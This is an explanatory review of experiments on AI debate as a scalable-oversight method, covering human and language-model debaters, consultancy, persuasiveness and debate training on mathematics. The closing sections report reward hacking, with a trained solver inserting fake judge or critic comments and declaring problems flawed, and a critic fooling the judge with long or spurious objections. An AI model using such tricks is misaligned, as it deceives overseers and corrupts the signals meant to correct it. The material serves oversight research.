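Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used these texts to test the shortest possible debate. For each question, they kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. They hired 14 experienced writers, who read the story and argued for whichever answer they were assigned. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, since a wrong answer is harder to defend.

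The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story. Three different judges answered each question. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well. The table shows how often they were right, grouped by whether the wrong answer had tempted people who skimmed the text, people who read it carefully, or both.

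| What judges saw | Wrong answer tempted skimmers | Wrong answer tempted careful readers | Wrong answer tempted both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and quotations | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by about 2 to 5 points. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

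They thought one reason might be that neither writer had answered the other's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten professional writers wrote a reply to each of the original arguments. The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, hiring 32 freelancers for a trial and keeping the best 16. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement, and answered after the opening arguments and again after the replies.

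The judges could also decline to answer. At first, the payments made it worthwhile to answer only when a judge was at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this to 75%, because judges had been overconfident. These are the results of the second judgement, after the replies:

| Answering pays if judge is | What judges saw | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
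| 60% sure | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% sure | Story, quotations, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% sure | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% sure | Story, quotations, arguments and replies | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

The arguments made judges slightly less accurate under the first set of payments and made no difference under the second. The replies didn't help either. Under the first set, judges were right 72.8% of the time after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the replies. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only 16 judges the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

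### Why good arguments did not help

Poor writing was probably not the reason. Parrish and colleagues read a sample of the texts and rated each from 1 to 10 according to whether the writer could have made a better case. Arguments averaged 7.5 when they defended the right answer and 7.2 when they defended the wrong one, while replies averaged 7.9 and 7.1 respectively. About 90% of the replies for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers addressed the opposing argument directly, as the researchers wanted.

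But both sides could write well, so good writing did little to help judges decide whom to believe. The quotations were a more reliable guide. In a survey after the first experiment, judges who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who said they hadn't. Whether they had read the arguments made no significant difference.

Quotations have limits too. In one story, an alien ship is carrying human passengers, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer has bounty hunters in place of the masters. Both writers quoted the ship's statement that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The honest writer replied that the story never mentions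 bounty hunters. That settles the question if it is true, but no quotation can show that something is missing from a story, so the judge has to search the text or take the writer's word for it.

Judges were also influenced by things that had little to do with the truth. In the first experiment, each extra quotation made them about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Longer arguments also had a slight advantage. About a quarter of the judges in the survey said they distrusted the arguments and had stopped using them. This is understandable, since one of the two arguments was always for a wrong answer, but a judge who ignores both arguments cannot benefit from debate.

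Some of the questions may not have suited debate. When a question was about a fact, the writer defending the wrong answer had to lie or take something out of context, which was a clear disadvantage. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers could be reasonable, with one only somewhat better. Parrish and colleagues suspected that these questions made reading comprehension an especially difficult test for debate.

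There is little evidence that more time or more turns would have helped. In trials for the first experiment, giving judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference to those who saw arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues later compared one-turn and two-turn debates between trained language models and found that judges were equally accurate with both.

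The judges at New York University also needed the debaters less than a judge normally would. They could look through the story themselves, and they were already right about three-quarters of the time when shown the relevant quotations. In 2023, Michael and colleagues also used QuALITY stories but hid them from the judges.

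## 2023–2024: The first measured debates between language models

The judges in the 2022 experiments could skim the story, and the writers' arguments did not help them. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges and used both people and GPT-4 as debaters, in the first careful comparison of the two. Debate beat consultancy when people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. By early 2024, Khan and colleagues had found clear gains from debate on the same kind of question, using a newer version of GPT-4. That summer, Kenton and colleagues found that most of the gain over a judge working alone disappeared when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

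### Hiding the story

Nineteen people took part in the experiment at New York University, each as both debater and judge. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team and six were members of the research team. They argued about QuALITY questions that were hard to answer after skimming the story and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. A session went as follows:

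1. The judge reads the question and says how likely each answer is.
2. The debaters, who have read the story, write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge asks questions or comments, gives new probabilities, and either ends the debate or asks for another round.
4. In each further round, the debaters speak one after the other.

A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations from the story. A consultant had twice as much space, so judges could read the same amount per round from one expert as from two.

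A judge who gave the right answer a probability of *p* after asking for *t* more rounds scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge scored −1 for rating both answers equally likely, about −0.15 for giving the right answer 90%, and about −3.3 for giving it 10%. Judges therefore did best by reporting what they believed and stopping when they expected to learn little from another round.

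Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies:

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

The evidence for human debate's ten-point advantage over human consultancy is not overwhelming. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. The consultancies also started four months after the debates, with a somewhat different mix of people, although the result remained just significant when the researchers adjusted for differences between judges. They thought the highest possible accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as right.

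Besides hiding the story, Michael and colleagues had made two changes since 2022. They let judges question the debaters, and they set no fixed end to a debate, so a debater who lied always had to expect a reply. They suspected that all of these changes helped, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

They also looked for obfuscated arguments, which had stopped OpenAI's work on physics puzzles, and did not find them to be a significant problem. A story is an easier setting in this respect because the honest debater can often quote a passage that contradicts the liar. The physics debaters had no text to quote.

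When judges of human debates got the answer wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46% of cases. In a third of cases, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after switching to the other answer. The most common problem in consultancies, found in 52% of mistakes, was that the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage.

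### What GPT-4 did badly

Unlike most of the models tested on QuALITY in 2021, the version of GPT-4 that Michael and colleagues used could process a whole story along with the debate. Its limit was 32,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), and the stories averaged about 6,300.

GPT-4 made poor use of the text. GPT-4 debaters quoted about a third as much new material per round as human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted repeated text they had already shown the judge, compared with 3% for humans. Judges said afterwards that it was hard to get new quotations from the model even by asking. They also rated how well debaters responded to their opponents on a scale from 1 to 5, giving GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and human debaters an average of only 2.5.

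GPT-4 was also a bad liar. Judges believed human consultants 40% of the time when they defended the wrong answer, but believed GPT-4 only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant (87%) than with an honest one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie reveals the consultant's dishonesty, while judges always have some doubt about a consultant they haven't caught lying. GPT-4's consultancies therefore scored well partly because the model was bad at defending wrong answers.

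Under the rule used to score the judges, a judge who answered "50%" at the start and stopped there would have scored higher than the average for GPT-4 debates (−1.20), GPT-4 consultancies (−1.16) or human consultancies (−1.24). Only human debates, which averaged −0.89, did better than an immediate answer of 50%.

When the debaters were skilled people instead of GPT-4, judge accuracy was higher in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). Michael and colleagues concluded optimistically that, if this pattern continued, debate would become more useful as models got better at arguing. But people and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides skill, and neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. Testing the hypothesis would require many debaters of different strengths.

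### Anthropic's debaters who never saw each other

Researchers at Anthropic had run into the same weakness. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reports that in earlier attempts the models failed to engage with their opponents and weren't coherent enough for several rounds. To find out whether models at the level of Claude 2 could be used for debate research at all, he dropped the back-and-forth. Each debater wrote one opening statement, which tried to answer the most obvious objections in advance, and never saw the other's statement.

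This was part of a joint research programme with the New York University group. The programme departed from the 2018 design in several ways. The judge reads the whole exchange instead of ruling only on the point where the argument ended. Experimenters train the judge on questions with known answers, and a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete case. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) described the aim as a method whose answers people can trust, even if it does not work for every question.

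Radhakrishnan also used QuALITY questions with two answers and a hidden text. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge model had instructions to trust only the verified ones. On 500 questions that the models had not trained on, the judge's accuracy was 73.1% before training and 77.7% after it. A judge model that saw only the question and the two answers was right about 67% of the time, so the arguments added about 6 percentage points to the untrained judge's accuracy and 11 to the trained judge's.

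The debaters were also trained by a form of self-play and became more persuasive, but judges were not clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger. Radhakrishnan thought this was probably because the models had limited ability. Accuracy depended much more on whether the two sides were evenly matched, which is one of the requirements from 2018.

### Sixteen drafts of every argument

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, released in late 2023, debate over three rounds. They hid QuALITY's science-fiction stories from the judges and gave them the same kind of quotation check. In each round, the two debaters wrote up to 150 words each at the same time. A consultant had 300 words per round, and each consultant model defended the right answer to a question in one session and the wrong answer in another.

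To get more persuasive debaters without training them, the researchers used *best-of-N* sampling:

1. The debater writes 16 versions of its next argument.
2. Software checks the quotations in each version.
3. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which cannot see the story, reads each version next to a dummy reply that only says "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
4. The version that makes this copy most confident in the debater's answer goes into the debate.

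The procedure treats both sides the same way and doesn't require anyone to know which answer is right. It has a small version of the effect that training with the judge's verdict as the reward would have.

The main results were:

| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

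The model judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the debaters, so its only disadvantage was that it had not seen the story. When given the full text, it was right 92.5% of the time. The researchers selected the 21 paid human judges from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well, not for accuracy.

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 47 questions and 953 judgements. The 60% baseline comes from a different batch of 24 questions, because people would remember a story they had already judged. Batches vary in difficulty, so the gain of 28 percentage points over unaided guessing is approximate. Human accuracy in debates was fairly stable, though. It ranged from 86% to 92% across several earlier batches with different prompts and GPT-4 debaters, and it exceeded accuracy in consultancy in every one.

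Quanta Magazine contrasted the model judge's score of 76% with debate with its 54% in tests without debate, which were consultancies. The judge alone scored 48%. The magazine also quoted Michael as saying that the models were now "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results".

Combining several verdicts raised accuracy in debates further. When Khan and colleagues pooled six human judges' answers to a question and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy in debates reached up to 98%. Taking a majority vote over repeated GPT-4-Turbo judgements added about 4 percentage points in debate but slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy. This fits the threshold for combining judges that Irving and Askell had described.

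### Does persuasiveness help the truth?

Critics of debate had worried since 2018 that it would reward models for being convincing rather than right. Khan and colleagues could test this because they had debaters of many different strengths. They made 20 debaters out of four language models by varying the number of drafts and by letting some debaters revise their arguments in response to criticism. These played a tournament, and the researchers gave each one an *Elo rating*, the measure that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

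1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5 with 16 drafts had a rating of −60. According to the rating formula, GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of their debates.

Nearly all the debaters did better when they argued for the right answer, and the advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When copies of the same debater then argued against each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debater was more persuasive. But in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

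Part of this contrast follows from how consultancy and debate work. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. The judge is then correct in 80% of the first cases and 60% of the second, or 70% overall if the two are equally common. If extra persuasiveness raises the consultant's success rates to 90% and 60%, the judge's accuracy falls to 65%, because the success rate for wrong answers had more room to rise. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive and only one can win, so accuracy rises if the truth gives the honest side better arguments.

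For the stories Khan and colleagues used, more persuasive debaters apparently made judges more accurate. This is the best early evidence for the proposal's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the effect depended on the setup. When a different model from the judge chose among the drafts, judges were less accurate and their accuracy was less closely tied to the debaters' persuasiveness. In the nine tasks of Kenton and colleagues, stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate, mainly when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. Choosing the best of four drafts raised the debaters' ratings but did not significantly improve judge accuracy. Of the three experiments, including Radhakrishnan's, one found a strong effect and two found a weak effect or none.

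### What verified quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit came from the quotations. With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, they ran three versions of the experiment, in which debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone.

The Parrish experiments in 2022 had similarly found that human writers' quotations helped judges but their arguments didn't. In both cases, free prose let the dishonest side explain the evidence away. Debates using only quotations, which are close to the 2018 digit game, were more effective than debates that included arguments. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiment because they are more natural to read and closer to how people use language models.

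To check a quotation, the software searched the story for the quoted words, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. It marked the quotation as verified if it found them and unverified if it did not. Unlike the GopherCite system, it did not stop a model from inventing a passage, but the judge could see that the passage had failed the check. Model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

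Khan and colleagues point out that without a check on quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and a judge who had never read the original could not tell. Better debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker ones more often made quotations up. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations to decide.

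Choosing quotations was still the debaters' main weakness. In 67% of the debates where human judges picked the wrong answer, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Often it failed to use a sentence from the story that proved the right answer or refuted the dishonest debater. In 26% of these debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotations.

This kind of check also works unusually well with a text. Khan and colleagues expected debates in other subjects to need different sources of evidence, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics.

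### When the judge can see everything

On QuALITY, an unaided judge has little information, so almost any genuine quotation is useful. Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debates in which the judge had the same material as the debaters. GPT-4 argued both sides of a question, and another copy of GPT-4 judged. On nine of ten standard tests, the judge did worse after a debate than a single model did by answering on its own, for instance after reasoning step by step. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. When GPT-4 debated in front of a weaker judge, Claude 2, the judge scored no higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, than it did alone.

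Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, made this comparison systematically. They used nine sets of questions, each reduced to one right and one wrong answer, and sampled 128 questions from each:

| What the judge saw | Subjects |
|---|---|
| The question, but not the article the debaters could quote | long stories (QuALITY), short factual passages, explanations of graduate-level science questions |
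| Everything the debaters saw | college-level knowledge, mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions, graduate-level science |
| Everything the debaters saw, including images | college-level questions with pictures |

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. Each debate lasted three rounds.

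Debate was more accurate than consultancy in all three groups of tasks. When there was a hidden article, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers, except with Gemma 7B. Simply giving the judge the article worked best of all, even for the weakest judge. When nothing was hidden and the questions were in text only, the comparison with unaided answers depended on the judge:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
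|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | lower |
| GPT-3.5 | higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | lower |

Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no advantage over it. The two judges of intermediate strength are the most relevant to supervising a stronger model, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. On the picture questions, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

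Several things could explain why the gains shrank. The most basic is that quotations from a hidden text give the judge facts it lacked, which help even when the arguments are poor. If the judge can see the whole problem, the debaters have to improve the judge's reasoning, which is harder. The judge can also ignore the debaters and answer from its own knowledge.

The debaters also lose their best tool, the certified passage, when nothing is hidden from the judge. In a dispute over a step in a calculation, they have no such passage to quote, and a weak judge may be no better at assessing the objection than the step itself. Khan and colleagues also found that GPT-4 debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case on the graduate-level science questions, which GPT-4 answered correctly less than 40% of the time.

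Another explanation, Kenton and colleagues suggested, is that developers train and select models to answer questions directly, not to judge debates. A judge trained for the task might do better. Telling judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or made them less accurate, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters', which was better. The researchers did not test that explanation.

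### Roger's objection to consultancy

If debate hardly beats a judge working alone, the case for it rests largely on its advantage over consultancy. Fabien Roger questioned that comparison in *Open consultancy* (March 2024). Making the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time prevents a model that may be trying to deceive people from choosing which falsehoods to promote. Roger argued that this precaution is unnecessary because a developer can let the model choose its own answer, as long as training rewards it for making the answer and its justification as convincing as possible.

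Two hypothetical cases show why. In the first, the best argument for the right answer convinces the judge 80% of the time, and the best argument for the wrong answer does so 60% of the time. In the second, the figures are reversed.

| | Judge accuracy if the experimenter assigns the answer | Judge accuracy if the consultant picks the more convincing answer |
|---|---|---|
| The truth is more convincing | 60% | 80% |
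| The falsehood is more convincing | 40% | 20% |

Assigning answers moves the result towards 50% whether truth or falsehood is more convincing. This loses much of the benefit when truth is more convincing, and when falsehood is more convincing it hides some of the damage only by adding noise. An open consultant trained to win has an incentive to tell the truth whenever the truth is easier to argue for, and debate depends on the same condition. Roger therefore advised trusting an open consultant's answer after this training.

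Akbir Khan, first author on the persuasiveness experiments, disagreed in a reply to Roger. He argued that judges in a consultancy have great difficulty telling truth from lies because they hear only one case. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who read only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge would see both and have to choose, and Khan thought debate worked because of this comparison.

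Roger and Khan could both be right. Roger's point is that if half the consultants must defend something false, a method can beat consultancy without being better than asking a model for its answer. Khan's point is about what happens when the model is wrong or tries to mislead the judge.

Kenton and colleagues adopted Roger's idea and separated these two situations. In their open consultancy, the consultant defended the answer it would have given if asked directly. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions without one and 71% of the questions with images. In open debate, one debater defended that answer and the other had to oppose it.

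Judges agreed with an open consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, they accepted somewhat fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones. Overall, judges were still more accurate with open consultancy than with debate on the questions with a hidden article. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either, and the weaker judges were more accurate with consultancy.

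If a model is right 84% of the time, someone who only wants the best available answer should usually believe it. But someone training the model needs to know about the other 16%, because a judge who approves those answers rewards the model for its mistakes. Open consultancy gives almost no information about these errors. Kenton and colleagues therefore considered open debate more promising than open consultancy for training, even though its accuracy was lower or equal.

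Kenton and colleagues had not tested quite what Roger proposed, however. Commenting on their forum post about the results, he noted that their consultant argued for what it believed, while his would have learned to pick whatever was most convincing. No one yet knew whether honesty was the best strategy for a consultant trained that way, and finding out would probably require training one. The open debates had a similar limitation, because the researchers reused their assigned debates and marked one side as the model's own choice. No debater could therefore agree with its opponent or choose an answer strategically.

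### Replying to an opponent and defending a wrong answer

The 2018 proposal depends on replies, since each one brings the dispute closer to something the judge can settle. GPT-4 could barely reply in this way in the debates Michael and colleagues ran, and Anthropic's earlier debaters could not. GPT-4-Turbo was better, but in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the honest debater had not adequately answered its opponent in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong.

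More replies between debaters did not make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues tried debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after one or two. They used three, the fewest that let a debater make a criticism and then defend itself. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters between rounds. In Radhakrishnan's experiment, judges became more accurate with help from debaters who had never read each other's statements.

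Most of the measured benefit therefore seems to have come from having two opponents choose evidence from a long text, not from the exchange between them. Reading the text and quoting it accurately were the abilities that mattered. For example, when Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on transcripts of human debates, they had to cut the science-fiction stories short because it could not take in a whole story along with the debate. It improved somewhat as a debater but remained weaker than Claude 2. The result about replies may be specific to questions about stories, where one well-chosen quotation can settle a dispute. An argument about a long proof might need every step of the exchange.

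A debater must also be willing to argue for an answer it believes is wrong, at least in assigned debate. Developers had trained the models of 2023 to be honest and helpful, and these models often conceded. On MMLU and similar tests, a debater with the wrong answer might point out the error in its own solution. Khan and colleagues could not stop this by changing the instructions, and small changes in wording could make it worse. Rewording one part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on another 3% of the questions.

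Debate looks better than it is when the dishonest debater concedes. If that debater always concedes, the judge is right 100% of the time, but only because the experimenter knew which answer was wrong and made a model defend it. If neither the experimenter nor the model knew the answer, no concession would reveal it. Khan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to improve debaters' win rate across both sides of a question rather than the judge's accuracy. They also advise against telling a debater that its answer is wrong, since that makes it more likely to concede.

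QuALITY made wrong answers easier to defend, because a long story usually contains something that appears to support a well-chosen one. This was one reason Khan and colleagues recommended it; another was that the text was easy to hide from the judge. Debate between language models therefore first worked in a setting that suited their abilities. They could search the text for support and prove that a quotation was real, and they did not have to invent a convincing falsehood from nothing.

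Kenton and colleagues also worried that training their own debaters to be honest might have held back the dishonest side. Michael and colleagues warned that if researchers only ever used such models, effective ways of lying might first appear in much more capable systems, and the honest debaters would never have had to learn how to answer them.

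## 2024–2026: Training models on debate

The 2018 proposal was a way of training models, but most of the language models that debated in 2023 and early 2024 were not trained on the outcomes of their debates. Anthropic tried such training in 2023, but it did not clearly make judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear gain in September 2024. Two years later, Google DeepMind trained a much more capable model on debates in which the judge could see everything.

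### Learning from a judge's confidence

By 2024, researchers could use a commercial fine-tuning service to build the model of human verdicts that Irving and colleagues had called for. Arnesen and colleagues, at New York University, trained GPT-4-Turbo on the decisions of human judges in two earlier sets of experiments. Before this training, the model was overconfident and sided with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

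The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in a version that could read a whole QuALITY story. The model first imitated transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. Then it improved through self-play:

1. Two copies debate a question about a story the judge cannot see. Each has two turns, and one copy is the learner.
2. At each of its turns, the learner writes two versions of its speech, and the debate continues separately from each.
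3. At the end of every branch, the judge says how likely the learner's answer is to be right.
4. A speech's reward is the judge's average confidence over the branches that follow it.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write the better speech of each pair.

The usual form of this technique, direct preference optimization, records only which of two texts was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. If the two speeches earned rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, training aimed for the model to prefer the first with probability

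1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

The target is calculated without using the correct answer. Rewards of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of about 80%, while rewards of 0.80 and 0.78 give about 53%, so near-ties hardly change the model.

After training, the model won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. The researchers then had each version debate itself on 433 other questions. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters, a difference that would occur by chance less than one time in a million. The gain is small, and it comes from questions about hidden stories, which had already suited debate.

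### Why training consultants did not help

The same training made consultants more persuasive. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time at first and about half the time at the end, but became no more accurate.

After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this trend was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. Its verdicts ranked the successive versions of the debater almost exactly as the trained judge's did (a correlation of 0.98), but the two judges agreed much less about the consultants (0.51). Apparently the consultants had learned, in part, to persuade the particular judge they were trained with.

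Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent discourages bare assertions, because they look weaker next to a claim supported by a quotation. If a trick such as repetition works equally well for true and false answers, learning it makes a model more persuasive without giving the judge more information.

They also tried to find out which part of a debate does the work, by letting the judge compare two consultants who had never seen each other's speeches. These are the averages over all stages of training:

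| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate. The debaters' replies account for at most two, and Arnesen and colleagues think even those may come from training against an opponent. Earlier experiments with stories had also found little benefit from replies. Replies still added little after training, although the proposal's central claim is about refuting lies.

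### Rewarding persuasion or rewarding truth

If experimenters know the right answers, they could reward debaters for helping the judge find them instead of for winning. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They changed only the models' instructions, not their weights.

The researchers started with 35 one-line prompts in seven styles, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" and "You lie". They compared the prompts in tournaments of debates about QuALITY stories. After each tournament, they dropped the worse half of each style and had a language model write variations on the rest. As a check, they reversed the selection for one style, bad persuasion. After 20 generations, they tested the best 15 prompts on new questions.

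The two versions differed only in how prompts moved up. In the persuasion version, a prompt moved up by winning debates, while in the truth version, prompts were paired and both moved up when the judge chose the right answer.

Judges are usually less accurate when prompts are used on new questions than on the questions used to develop them. This drop in accuracy was smaller for the persuasion prompts in 83% of the comparisons, by up to 13.94 percentage points. The truth prompts often scored higher on the original questions, but the persuasion prompts frequently did as well or better on the new ones.

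This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Some comparisons used only three questions for the tournaments and three for the test, and prompts can easily become too specialised for three known answers. With 100 questions and a medium-sized model, the drop was 1.61 points smaller for the truth prompts. A small drop also doesn't mean high accuracy, since a prompt that scores 60% on both sets has no drop.

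Honest styles did not always win either. In one run, prompts based on logic led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. For this reason, Reedi and colleagues advise against rewarding persuasion alone.

### Mathematics with nothing hidden

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training debaters across a capability gap on competition mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge saw the whole problem, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

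The debater was a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash that had so far been trained only on examples. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. By itself, the judge solved about 67% of new problems. The debater started slightly below that figure and soon passed it.

One copy of the model, Alice, writes a solution, and another, Bob, writes a short critique. Both can first reason at length in private. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right, and the votes determine how the reward is split between Alice and Bob. Kenton and colleagues compared this with two ways of training Alice alone. In the baseline, the same judge read her solution without a critique. In the other, a program, rather than the judge, compared her answer with the correct one. The debate and baseline runs used the correct answers only to measure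 progress.

With the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy on new problems peaked early and then fell. With debate, her accuracy peaked later and then stayed level.

| Training | Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob | judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone | correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The two-point difference is probably real, but it is less certain than the reported 99.87% probability implies, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. There were also only four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run trained on correct answers.

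Kenton and colleagues consider the fact that accuracy stayed level after its peak more important than the two points. With mathematics, a developer can see when accuracy starts to fall and go back to an earlier version of the model. But debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, where nobody would know when to stop training.

### How reward can rise while answers get worse

To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses:

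MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* and *FN* are the numbers of right solutions that the judge approves and rejects. *FP* and *TN* are the same for wrong solutions. Suppose Alice submits 100 solutions at two points in training, and 75 are right each time:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved | 70 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
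| Wrong solutions approved | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Average reward | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| MCC | 0.73 | 0.34 |

In this invented example, Alice is no better at mathematics, but her reward has risen by a quarter because the judge now accepts most of her mistakes. In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

In the baseline, Alice's most common trick was to add comments that seemed to come from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions had such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

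Such tricks may be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of the problems, the one that learned from correct answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. The baseline's reward carried over more easily. The researchers suggest that a weakness in the judge is the same for every question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a few questions on which a model can fool the judge might be enough to teach it tricks it then uses everywhere.

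Two other attempted remedies did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge saw two solutions and had to pick the better one. In the other, Alice had to write short numbered steps.

### Why Bob needed a word limit

Debate worked only when the researchers penalised Bob for long critiques. Kenton and colleagues describe early experiments without this penalty, in which his critiques grew longer and longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured long critiques whether or not they were right. The penalty applied above 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and all three limits gave similar accuracy. The researchers now think that debate training with current models probably produces a critic who learns to fool the judge by default. They also describe a concurrent experiment in which another group used easier problems. Alice's counterpart also became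 more accurate in that experiment, while the critic won with spurious objections.

Irving and colleagues had also wanted short statements, to make manipulation harder. But in mathematics Bob may need more than the 150-word limit to explain a subtle mistake, and the limit did not make him honest. In most runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because only objections could earn him any reward. Some of his objections were about steps that Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether the numbers in a problem should be real or complex, and these seldom won most of the votes.

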